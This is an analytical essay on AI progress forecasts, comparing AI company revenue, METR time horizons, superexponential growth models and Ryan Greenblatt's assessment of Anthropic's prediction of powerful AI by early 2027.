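World output is about $111 trillion a year, and roughly half, or $55 trillion, goes to workers. Reuters, citing a source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In September Axios, citing unnamed people, put OpenAI's near $70 billion. Their combined revenue of about $135 billion would have to grow about 400-fold to match world labour income. Counting other AI companies' revenue would make that multiple somewhat smaller.

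OpenAI's revenue has roughly tripled each year since 2024. At that rate, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $55 trillion in about five and a half years. Anthropic's revenue grew about 300-fold in the three years to spring 2026, or nearly sevenfold a year. At sevenfold a year, the combined revenue would get there in about three years. If human-level AI is to arrive in 12 months and immediately earn that much, revenue must jump by the equivalent of four and a half years of growth at the slower rate or two years at the faster one. Counting only cognitive work lowers the target to $35 trillion, which shortens each jump by five months or less.

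The price of AI affects the size of the jump more than the exact size of the labour market does. Competition could make AI much cheaper than the people it replaces. If AI cost a tenth of their wages for the same work, the revenue target would be $5.5 trillion, and the jump would fall to 2.4 years on the slower trend and 0.9 on the faster one. Customers also take time to adopt new technology, so revenue from the first human-level system might be far below what workers earn. In that case, human-level AI could arrive next year with no jump in revenue.

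High revenue could also overstate AI's capability, because a few narrow uses, such as programming, could earn a great deal while AI remained unable to do most jobs. If Anthropic's revenue grew another 300-fold over the next three years, and again over the three years after that, it would reach $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times today's world output. Either growth will slow well before then or AI will make the world economy vastly larger, and we can't tell which to expect from the revenue data. If revenue only doubled each year from now on, it would take almost nine years to match labour income.

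### Benchmarks and practical work

The time horizon and the Epoch index both rely on tests, and critics argue that tests overstate what AI can do in practice. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's results are almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. A computer scores the tasks, which limits how open-ended they can be. The AI does not have to work with other people or other AI systems, it rarely has to ration resources, and its mistakes usually have minor consequences. Witkin also thinks that METR timed too few people, and that they were unrepresentative.

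METR accepts much of the criticism about realism. It found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it with an automatic check.

If AI is much weaker in practice than on benchmarks, the same forecast requires a larger jump. Naam gave a figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI's real research tasks. If AI starts there and the length of tasks it can handle doubles every four months, it would need a jump equal to about 40 months of progress at that rate to handle year-long tasks at an 80% success rate within 12 months. Starting from the benchmark-based estimate, it would need a jump of about 19 months.

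The usual reply is that if practical time horizons stay a fixed fraction of measured ones, they double just as fast, so the gap delays human-level AI without slowing progress. This reply depends on whether practical ability is improving at the same rate as measured ability.

OpenAI's records of its own research offer a rough check. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%, so the agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. Fitting a logistic curve similar to METR's to the two rates for each month gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling about every five months.

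That is not much slower than METR's trend, which supports the reply. But the level is far lower. Starting from 2.2 hours with a five-month doubling time, AI would need a jump of about three years' progress to reach a work-year horizon in 12 months, compared with eight months' progress on METR's November figures. The five-month doubling time is a crude estimate from two points, and OpenAI warns that its employees may have changed the mix of tasks they give to agents. Naam's evidence of slower growth in practice is for an 80% success rate. Both findings could be right if the length of tasks AI can complete some of the time is growing faster than the length it can complete reliably.

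A constant discount also cannot account for abilities that AI lacks altogether. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a post from early 2025, describes a slow scenario in which AI keeps improving at neatly packaged problems but people still have to do the rest of each job. If AI did half a job instantly and a person did the other half at the usual speed, output would only double. The post argues that replacing people at more than 95% of economic activity would probably require several more breakthroughs, including ways for AI to learn continuously and to handle messy problems that depend on context.

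The post counts one breakthrough of that size, training models to reason, in the roughly two years between GPT-4 and OpenAI's o3. If three more were needed and each took two years, the gap would be six years, and a forecast of human-level AI in 12 months would require a jump of five years. Counting breakthroughs is an even rougher measure than revenue, since people disagree about what qualifies and several could arrive together. But it can show that an ability is missing when a rising average would hide it.

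The main uncertainty is how far success on checkable tasks carries over to other work. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction. OpenAI's researchers reported a similar divide in their own work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but people still supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. However, one researcher who works on the early stages of training said an agent had suggested important ideas there.

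## Can steady acceleration take the place of a jump?

Human-level AI could in principle arrive long before its trend date without any single large advance, as long as each step of progress took less time than the one before. On an exponential trend, the doubling time stays the same. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, growth is superexponential and can produce in months the progress that would have taken years on the old trend.

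### Doublings that keep getting shorter

In the earlier example, AI's time horizon had to grow from 16 hours to a work-year of 2,048 hours, which takes seven doublings. At four months each, they take 28 months. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before (3.6 months, then 3.2). The seven doublings then take about 21 months.

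If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, the total is

**time for n doublings = D × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)**

As n grows, rⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even infinitely many doublings take only D ÷ (1 − r). Here r is 0.9, so the limit is 40 months. The formula must stop describing reality before then, but it could hold until AI has passed human level.

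| Each doubling is shorter by | Time for seven doublings | Length of the seventh | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28 months | 4 months | no limit |
| 10% | 21 months | 2.1 months | 40 months |
| 20% | 16 months | 1 month | 20 months |
| 31% | 12 months | 13 days | 13 months |

Reaching a work-year in 12 months without a jump requires each doubling to take about 31% less time than the last. Progress then averages only 2.3 times its past rate over the year, but reaches nine times that rate by the end.

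Milder acceleration makes little difference in so short a time. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon doubles 3.4 times in the first year instead of three, which cuts the required jump from 16 months of past progress to about 14.5. Over three years, the horizon doubles 22 times instead of nine. Steady acceleration can therefore replace a jump much more easily when the forecast date is a few years away than when it is next year.

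### The curve behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI 2027 forecasters published a model of when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. This is a lower bar than human-level AI. One version of the model extended METR's trend at an 80% success rate, starting from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave 45% weight to a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

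The choice of threshold matters less on such a curve than on an exponential trend. One forecaster thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of a month and a half, and another thought ten years. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, AI would reach the higher threshold 28 months after the lower one. On the accelerating curve, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the gap would be less than eight months.

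The blogger titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025) that neither theory nor data justified this particular curve. The date when it reaches infinity depends only on the first doubling time and how fast doubling times shrink, so the curve would still have reached infinity before the end of 2029 if AI's horizon had been a nanosecond instead of 15 minutes.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, and his co-authors replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is. This is a sensible fix, but it makes the forecast depend on where along the curve AI stands today, which past data can hardly show.

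To illustrate the problem, titotal fitted two three-parameter superexponential curves to METR's data. Both matched the past data closely, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. METR's series had only 11 points at the time, and METR had declined to fit anything more complex than an exponential.

Lifland and his co-authors agreed that many curves fit the data and that the recent speed-up was weak evidence for theirs. They relied mainly on two conceptual arguments. The first is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, since it would succeed however long the task took a person. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of computing power and research, the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially.

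Their other argument is that later doublings should be easier because they depend on different skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, which AI has to acquire subject by subject. Going from one-year to two-year tasks mostly takes better planning and better correction of mistakes, which carry over from one project to another. titotal doubted this because an amateur can often do a week's job by following tutorials, while a year's job needs someone with years of experience, and because AI has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

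The argument from infinite horizons shows at most that the curve must steepen eventually, which might not happen until after AI has passed human level. The argument from skills is more relevant to a near date. Lifland guessed that substantial steepening begins at horizons of weeks to months. In spring 2026 the longest horizon METR had measured was about two working days, so its data up to then provide little evidence about whether he is right.

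The exchange also uncovered a bug in how the model increased research speed over time. Besides the shrinking doublings, the model included a speedup of research from AI, so even its "exponential" curve steepened. Because of the bug, when titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI had made research slower in the past than it would have been without AI. Halfway to the superhuman coder, research was running at 3.1 times its unassisted speed, when Lifland had meant it to run at 1.9 times.

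Fixing the bug made the median date nine months later. All the corrections that critics prompted, along with a few smaller changes, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. Small changes in an assumed acceleration can move a forecast by years.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the first year of its own scenario with events and put progress on quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the scenario's superhuman coder would arrive 35 months after publication instead of 23, in early 2028 rather than March 2027.

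The grade is little evidence about the acceleration, most of which comes later in the scenario. But the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. By its later estimate, AI's help reached the level originally estimated for early 2025 only at the end of the year.

### Why faster coding speeds up progress by less

The usual reason to expect acceleration is that AI will speed up the research that improves AI. AI companies already use their models to write most of their code. This speeds up overall progress much less than it speeds up coding, because each stage of the research also depends on other inputs.

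Suppose coding takes up half of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times as fast. Choosing experiments and interpreting the results still take as long as before, so the researchers do the same work in 55% of the time and are 1.8 times as productive.

Research also requires computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model, and assumes that each input contributes to research in proportion to its share of the cost. On that assumption, making researchers 1.8 times as productive raises total research effort by only about 22%.

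Finally, AI improves through bigger training runs as well as better algorithms. Each year, algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computation a given result requires, has roughly tripled, while the computation used for training has grown four- to fivefold. Effective compute is the product of the two, and algorithms account for about two fifths of its growth on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms improve 22% faster and training runs grow as before, overall progress is therefore about 9% faster.

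In this example, making coding ten times as fast speeds up AI progress by less than 10%. The calculation is rough, but larger gains shrink in the same way. Staff at Anthropic estimated in a survey that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Even if they were right, the same calculation gives only about 25% faster progress overall. AI assistance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the rough doubling that METR found at Anthropic. Other possible causes include faster growth in the company's computing power and its catching up with competitors.

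The calculation changes once AI can do all the research. *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, notes that only a few hundred people at each leading company work on AI software, and that automation could quickly replace them with the equivalent of millions. It reports estimates that software would then initially improve 2 to 20 times as fast as before, but calls them very speculative.

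However, automation is unlikely to arrive all at once, because AI will learn some research tasks earlier than others. The results of research also take time to have an effect. Training a leading model takes about three months, although adjusting a trained model is quicker. Better chips designed by AI would take many months to manufacture in quantity, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Forethought therefore expects the most sudden speed-up in software and the least sudden in chip production.

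### When the loop sustains itself

If better AI speeds up research, which produces still better AI, progress might keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires more than automating research, because later improvements tend to take more work than earlier ones.

Their condition multiplies three quantities:

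**return to research × extra research effort from better AI × extra capability from better algorithms > 1**

The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1. At that value, research effort must double each time algorithmic efficiency doubles to keep progress at the same pace.

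On the Epoch Capabilities Index, each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point improvement in AI must therefore double research effort by itself, or raise it by about 15% per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by 15%.

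The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If engineers have since become four times as productive, their productivity has grown by about 9% per point. At this rate, each doubling of efficiency increases research effort by about 50%, but the loop requires research effort to double.

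A loop below the threshold still adds to progress. At 9% per point, each gain in efficiency leads to another about 0.56 times as large. Together with the original gain, these add up to about 2.3 times its size. Because the total is finite, progress then slows again unless the number of researchers or the amount of computing power keeps growing.

The 9% figure could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it covers only human work, not all of research. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be 4% per point. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the rate may have risen recently. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last nine points, the loop would already be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is increasing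 and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

An earlier analysis, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), reached a more optimistic result about the loop. It estimated that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, probably faster than research effort has grown. If AI automated all AI research while computer hardware stayed constant, each improvement would let companies run enough extra AI researchers to make the next one sooner, and dramatically better AI could follow within months.

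The two analyses differ mainly in the stage they describe. Today better AI speeds up only part of research, whereas after full automation doubling AI's efficiency can double the number of AI researchers. They also differ on the return to research. If it is exactly 1, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a fully automated loop would be right at the threshold between progress speeding up and fading, so a small error in either growth rate would change which of the two to expect.

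Limited computing power could slow this acceleration. Twice as many AI researchers will not get twice as much done if they have to wait for the same computers to run their experiments. Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for each experiment and training run, so the same hardware could support more of them.

That may not hold if the best new algorithms help only in very large training runs, as most algorithmic progress so far seems to have done. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms produce no further gain until computing power catches up. AI companies can use growing revenue to buy more computers, which adds a second, slower feedback loop.

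A self-sustaining acceleration can also stop. Suppose that training a model has two steps that need equal amounts of computation, and AI finds ways to reduce the computation for only one of them. Even if that step no longer needs any, the total only halves. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates while AI works on the parts it is good at, then stalls on the rest.

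A spurt of this kind might also not speed up the slowest-improving skills that human-level AI needs. If AI mainly speeds up work that a computer can check, such as making a training program run faster, progress on that work could accelerate for years without AI's judgment improving much.

### Has progress been speeding up?

The clearest evidence of a speed-up comes from Epoch's index. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

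Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, including the index and time horizons. It tested several kinds of curve by how well they predicted held-out data. Across those three measures, the best description was a pair of straight lines, one before the speed-up and one after, showing a single change of pace rather than continuing acceleration. (For time horizons, a straight line means a constant doubling time.) On the index, Epoch AI finds that the later line has stayed straight since September 2024.

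This pattern looks more like a move to a new training method than a strengthening feedback loop. It also makes it easy for forecasters to count the same speed-up twice. Someone who calculates the gap using the recent rate of 14 or 15 points a year has already included the 2024 acceleration, and needs a further acceleration to justify an earlier date.

Epoch's result is uncertain. The scores from before 2023 are unreliable, which affects the estimate of the slower early pace. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* notes that the method is designed to find a single moment of change, while real accelerations may be more gradual. Models also now reach the public sooner after training, which can make progress look faster than it is. In titotal's illustration, the delay falls from seven months to one. If that happened over two years, the models released in that time would reflect 30 months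 of progress, and the pace would appear to have risen by a quarter. That would explain only part of a 90% acceleration.

Whether progress looks steady or explosive also depends on how it is measured. *General capability* argues that the spacing of scores on Epoch's index comes from modelling assumptions, as with IQ, so equal gains in points need not be equal gains in ability. Lifland and his co-authors expect the index to rise steadily with the logarithm of effective compute, even while time horizons grow superexponentially.

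There are stronger signs of acceleration inside the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its own models "lead" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, although Anthropic used its models to make the ratings. Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In its comparison of research decisions by people and AI, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models. At OpenAI, the share of research computing used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in six months.

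These figures mostly describe how much work AI does, and more work need not mean proportionally faster progress. Lines of code are a particularly poor guide, since AI can write a lot of code that adds little. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has about doubled is a more direct measure of progress. According to Globaia, METR's figure is higher than the one in Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model, mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Unreleased models could also explain why the public record still looks like a straight line, since a recent speed-up would appear in them first.

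Before most of this evidence existed, forecasters thought a large speed-up was possible but unlikely. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of prediction, gave 8%. A doubling of the pace at one company in 2026 is a reason to raise those estimates, but it is well short of the ninefold pace that the 12-month example requires by its end.

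### When a smooth curve has the effects of a jump

Observers would have trouble anticipating that ninefold pace. In the example, the horizon starts at 16 hours and each doubling takes 31% less time than the last. After six months the horizon is a little over 50 hours, compared with 45 on the old trend. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was much wider than that gap, so METR could not reliably detect such a difference with its tests. After nine months the horizon is about 150 hours, twice the trend value, and in the last three months it rises to 2,048 hours.

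Those three months contain nearly four doublings, or 15 months of progress at the old rate. Anyone who saw a new model only once a quarter would therefore measure a jump of about a year by AI Impacts' formula, even though no single advance caused it.

Progress in the example would also be hard to keep smooth. The last doubling takes 13 days, while training a new leading model takes about three months. Developers could improve a model between training runs by adjusting it or giving it better tools, but unless training became much faster, at least part of the progress would have to come in steps.

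The practical effect of faster progress depends on how much unexpected progress happens before people can respond. If progress runs at k times its past rate and a response takes R years, AI gets ahead of the old trend by (k − 1) × R years of past progress before the response is ready. At nine times the past rate, AI gets two years ahead in the three months a company needs to test and secure a new model. At three times the past rate, it gets four years ahead in the two years a government needs to pass a law. A speed-up that leaves the company time to adapt can therefore affect the government as a jump would.

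A smooth speed-up could still give more warning than a jump. If it comes from AI doing more of the research, the change should show up in the companies' own records before the most rapid progress begins. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. A jump that depended on one missing idea might not show up in any of those figures until somebody had the idea.

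## What would powerful AI by early 2027 require?

In March 2025, Anthropic sent the White House its advice on AI policy. In a summary on its website, the company wrote, "We expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027." In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked out how fast AI would have to progress for this forecast to come true.

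### What Anthropic forecast

Anthropic's "powerful AI" would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. It would use the same digital tools as a person at a computer, work on complex tasks by itself for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had described it more fully in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, imagining millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Powerful AI is in most respects a higher bar than human-level AI.

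The company was less definite elsewhere. In the submission itself, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which extends the window to the end of 2027 and gives an earliest date rather than an expected one. Yet in the same document it stated without qualification that powerful AI will exist before the current US administration ends in January 2029. Amodei had written in his essay that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but could also take much longer.

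The wording matters because someone who thinks powerful AI has a 10% chance of arriving by early 2027 can truthfully say it "could" arrive by then, while "we expect" suggests a chance of more than half. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt assumed Anthropic meant a chance of about 50%.

He also made the definition easier to test. On his reading, powerful AI could do AI research with virtually no human help. It could take over nearly all the remote work at almost any one research company, and the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. If AI clearly can't do any of these things by the start of July 2027, he will count the forecast as wrong.

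### Working back from March 2027

Amodei said AI might be writing essentially all code by around March 2026. Greenblatt thought the share of code written by AI was hard to interpret, and he knew of no other predictions from Anthropic for early 2026, so he drew up his own milestones. He assumed Anthropic expected fairly smooth progress rather than one huge breakthrough, and he took the shape of the progress curve from the AI 2027 scenario.

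He estimated that the scenario reaches powerful AI in September 2027. He thought that real AI in October 2025 was about four months behind the scenario, at the level it gave for June 2025. To reach powerful AI by March 2027, the scenario's remaining 27 months of progress would have to happen in 17 months. Progress would have to be about 1.6 times as fast as in the scenario, which already included a great deal of acceleration.

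| Date | Engineering tasks that AI completes more often than not | Productivity of research engineers, as a multiple of working without AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (start) | 1.5 hours | 1.3 |
| March 2026 | one day | 1.8 |
| June 2026 | two weeks | almost 3 |
| September 2026 | many months | about 5 |
| December 2026 | virtually all research engineering | not applicable |

The tasks in the table are a random sample of an AI company's own engineering work. A task's length is the time it would take a decent engineer who has the right skills but no special knowledge of the project. By September 2026, AI on this path could do the job of a junior research engineer with a little management. It would automate AI research as a whole in February 2027 and become powerful AI in March.

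The length of these tasks has to double about every two months to get from 1.5 hours to a working day in five months. After that it has to double about once a month, if "many months" means four. METR's time horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019 and about every four months more recently. Progress would therefore have to be about twice as fast as the recent pace at first, and soon about four times as fast as the recent pace.

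### Why Greenblatt thought it unlikely

Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because the trends pointed to a later date. He read METR's trend as implying that, by the end of 2026, AI would succeed at 16-hour tasks half the time and at 3-hour tasks 80% of the time.

METR's tasks are easier to check than most work inside an AI company, so he guessed that AI's time horizon on the company's own tasks was half as long. Half of 16 hours is one working day, which is the path's milestone for March 2026. If the trend continued, AI would reach that milestone nine months late, when the path requires it to do all research engineering. He expected progress over the next year or two to be three to four times slower than on the path.

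Powerful AI by early 2027 would require a jump of roughly three to four years of progress. In October 2025, the path had 17 months to go. If the progress it called for in that time would take three to four times as long at the pace Greenblatt expected, it would take 51 to 68 months. Subtracting the 17 months available leaves a jump of 34 to 51 months. The jump could be larger, because the last part of the path relies on AI greatly speeding up its own development, and Greenblatt meant his comparison to apply only before that happened.

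He considered several reasons why progress might be faster than the trend. One was that AI would speed up AI research well before it could fully automate that research. He agreed that this could bring powerful AI much sooner, but thought the large gains would come only when AI was far more capable. He estimated that even if AI made engineers ten times as productive, overall progress might be only about 70% faster. He was also sceptical that developers were about to find a much better way to scale up reinforcement learning.

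Another possibility was that time horizons would start to grow superexponentially. To automate research engineering by the end of 2026, the curve would have had to steepen sharply within the next two doublings, while horizons were between about two and eight hours. Greenblatt thought one could choose a curve that steepened that soon and still roughly matched past data, but that a simpler curve fitted better.

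An algorithmic breakthrough could also have produced powerful AI by early 2027, and he thought one would probably be needed. But he estimated that breakthroughs large enough to break the trend in automated software engineering happen about once every ten years, and ordinary advances are already part of the trend. If breakthroughs come at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in 17 months is about 13%. The breakthrough would also have to come early enough and be large enough to take AI to Nobel level, so his 6% is fairly generous. He said that he had given some weight to the views of people who expected powerful AI very soon, including Amodei.

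Greenblatt was most persuaded by how quickly AI had improved at software engineering. In the 18 months to late 2025, it went from hardly being able to do any by itself to being fairly good at many kinds. Every benchmark anyone could name also seemed likely to reach its ceiling within a year or two. He thought another 18 months of such progress might be enough to automate engineering. This argument did not depend on a trend line, and he considered METR's trend too new and too abstract to rule it out. Partly for this reason, he gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineers more than ten times as productive by the end of 2026.

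Even if AI did all the engineering by then, he thought powerful AI would probably not arrive by early 2027. METR compares AI with good professionals, but full automation requires AI to beat the best engineers at their hardest tasks, and AI has often needed more than a year to get from the first level to the second. A few skills that are hard to train could also delay everything else. He thought one to four years might pass between automated engineering and powerful AI.

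### How 2026 compares

So far, AI has progressed faster than Greenblatt expected, but it has fallen well behind the path to powerful AI.

METR estimated in May 2026, rather than at the end of the year, that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview in March. If we halve the estimate, as Greenblatt did, AI reached the path's one-day milestone about on time. It may have been further ahead, since METR's tasks at the time could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

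AI fell behind the path after that. According to second-hand reports of METR's November results, the best models could finish tasks of about 40 hours, or one work week. The path reaches half that level, 20 hours or two and a half working days, in April. By September, the path requires tasks of many months.

The increase from 1.5 to 20 hours in 13 months is 3.7 doublings. Greenblatt's forecast implied about 2.2 doublings in that time, while the path needed almost nine by September. Measured in doublings, AI progressed about 1.7 times as fast as he had expected, but still far too slowly for powerful AI in March.

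OpenAI's records of its own research are less favourable. Its agents' success rates in October implied a 50% time horizon of roughly 2.2 hours, barely above the path's starting point a year earlier and well short of the working day that Greenblatt expected by December. The comparison is imperfect because these are research tasks rather than engineering tasks, but they are real work inside an AI company, which is what the path describes. The true horizon on such work may therefore be much less than half of METR's figure.

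### Easy to check, hard to judge

Greenblatt changed his own forecast early in 2026, mostly in February. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which Redwood Research published in April 2026, he wrote that AI could now often complete software engineering (SWE) projects that would take people months or years, provided the work was easy to check and didn't need many new ideas. He estimated that publicly available models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on such projects. That was around 20 times as long as their time horizon on METR's tasks, while he had expected it to be about four times as long.

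AI does well on these projects because it can write tests and then revise its program until it passes them. It still makes mistakes, but the tests catch most of them. In one case, Claude wrote a compiler for the programming language C almost entirely by itself. On the path to powerful AI, comparable projects became routine only in October or November 2026, so AI was more than six months ahead of that path in this area.

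Greenblatt also gave AI two very large software projects of his own. It did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, although the code was low quality. When he asked it to improve something in AI research that experts had already optimised, it made only between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, because it was poor at finding ideas and choosing which ones to pursue. He thought AI's judgment was improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks.

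Little AI research is easy to check. Most experiments need either a lot of computing power or someone with good judgment to design them and interpret the results. An AI that can build a compiler may therefore speed up research only moderately before a shortage of computing power or judgment holds it back.

Even so, Greenblatt raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. He gave a median date of early 2031 for a slightly easier milestone, the point at which an AI company would lose more by going back to the AI of 2020 than by dismissing all its human researchers.

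### How much faster do researchers work?

If the fourfold gain its staff reported is accurate, Anthropic was ahead of the path in March 2026. The path has AI making engineers 1.8 times as productive that month and almost three times as productive in June. The fourfold figure comes from a March poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams, who, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*, compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI.

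Greenblatt doubted that it was. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he guessed that the real multiple was about 1.55 for technical staff in general and 1.75 for research engineering. He had not expected engineers to reach 1.75 until the end of 2026. The 1.75 figure is also very close to the path's figure for March, so this measure, like METR's time horizons, suggests that AI was roughly on the path in the spring.

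People who say that AI makes them four times as productive may mean different things. An employee might need four times as long to do this week's tasks without AI, but some of those tasks may be ones nobody would have bothered with before. Greenblatt measures how much faster people would have to work without AI to be equally useful to the company. If that figure were four, he would expect the milestone he had put about five years away to arrive in about two and a half. That would still be late 2028, long after the date in Anthropic's forecast.

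Greenblatt expects such gains to speed up AI progress more than the calculation based on Cunningham and colleagues' figures suggests. He gives labour slightly more weight than computing power in research, and attributes two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms. With those weights, a workforce four times as productive makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, rather than 1.25 times. He is unsure of the weights, and the range he finds plausible for labour would make progress about 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

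METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has about doubled is the best evidence that events are still close to the path. With Greenblatt's central weights, AI would have to make staff about 5.3 times as productive to double the pace by itself, which is close to the path's figure of about five times for engineers in September. But at the bottom of METR's range, progress is only 1.3 times as fast, which would require staff to be about twice as productive. If AI made staff five times as productive as they would be without it, its time horizon on company work would probably also be much longer than a few days.

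Two simpler forecasts also suggest that the year's progress fell between the two paths. Greenblatt expected AI companies to have annualised revenue of around $100 billion by May 2027, and the reported figures for OpenAI and Anthropic alone passed that by September 2026. Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's share prospectus, Claude made over 90% of contributions to the company's own code in September 2026, 18 months after Amodei's forecast.

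### What the remaining months would have to bring

METR reportedly found a time horizon of one work week in November. The path's September milestone is tasks of about four months inside a company, which corresponds to about eight months on METR's scale. Getting from one work week to eight months takes five doublings, or 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling.

Greenblatt's range for the step from automated engineering to powerful AI starts at one year, and adding that year makes the gap 30 months. The real gap is probably larger, because AI that succeeds at half of all four-month tasks has not yet automated engineering.

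| Powerful AI arrives in | Months from November 2026 | Jump needed at the recent rate | Speed-up needed without a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 4 | 26 months | 7.5 |
| June 2027 | 7 | 23 months | 4.3 |
| December 2027 | 13 | 17 months | 2.3 |
| March 2028 | 16 | 14 months | 1.9 |

The recent rate already includes at least some of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. A 7.5-fold speed-up would have to come on top of that acceleration and begin immediately. Training a leading model takes about three months, so only one or two more generations could appear before the end of March.

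People at Anthropic still expect very capable AI soon. In January, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". But some recent forecasts by Anthropic staff give later dates than the March 2025 one. In September 2025, co-founder Jack Clark confirmed that Anthropic still expected something like the early-2027 date. By May 2026, he put the chance that an AI would train a more powerful successor with no human involvement at 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. On Greenblatt's path, AI reaches roughly that stage a month before it becomes powerful AI. A 30% chance of the earlier stage by 2027 is hard to reconcile with an even chance of the later one by early 2027.

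Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, expects AI to match or exceed top human experts in nearly every field around the end of 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns*. This is his personal view, and the level of ability he describes is close to Anthropic's definition of powerful AI. Moving the date from March to December 2027 reduces the required speed-up from 7.5 to 2.3.

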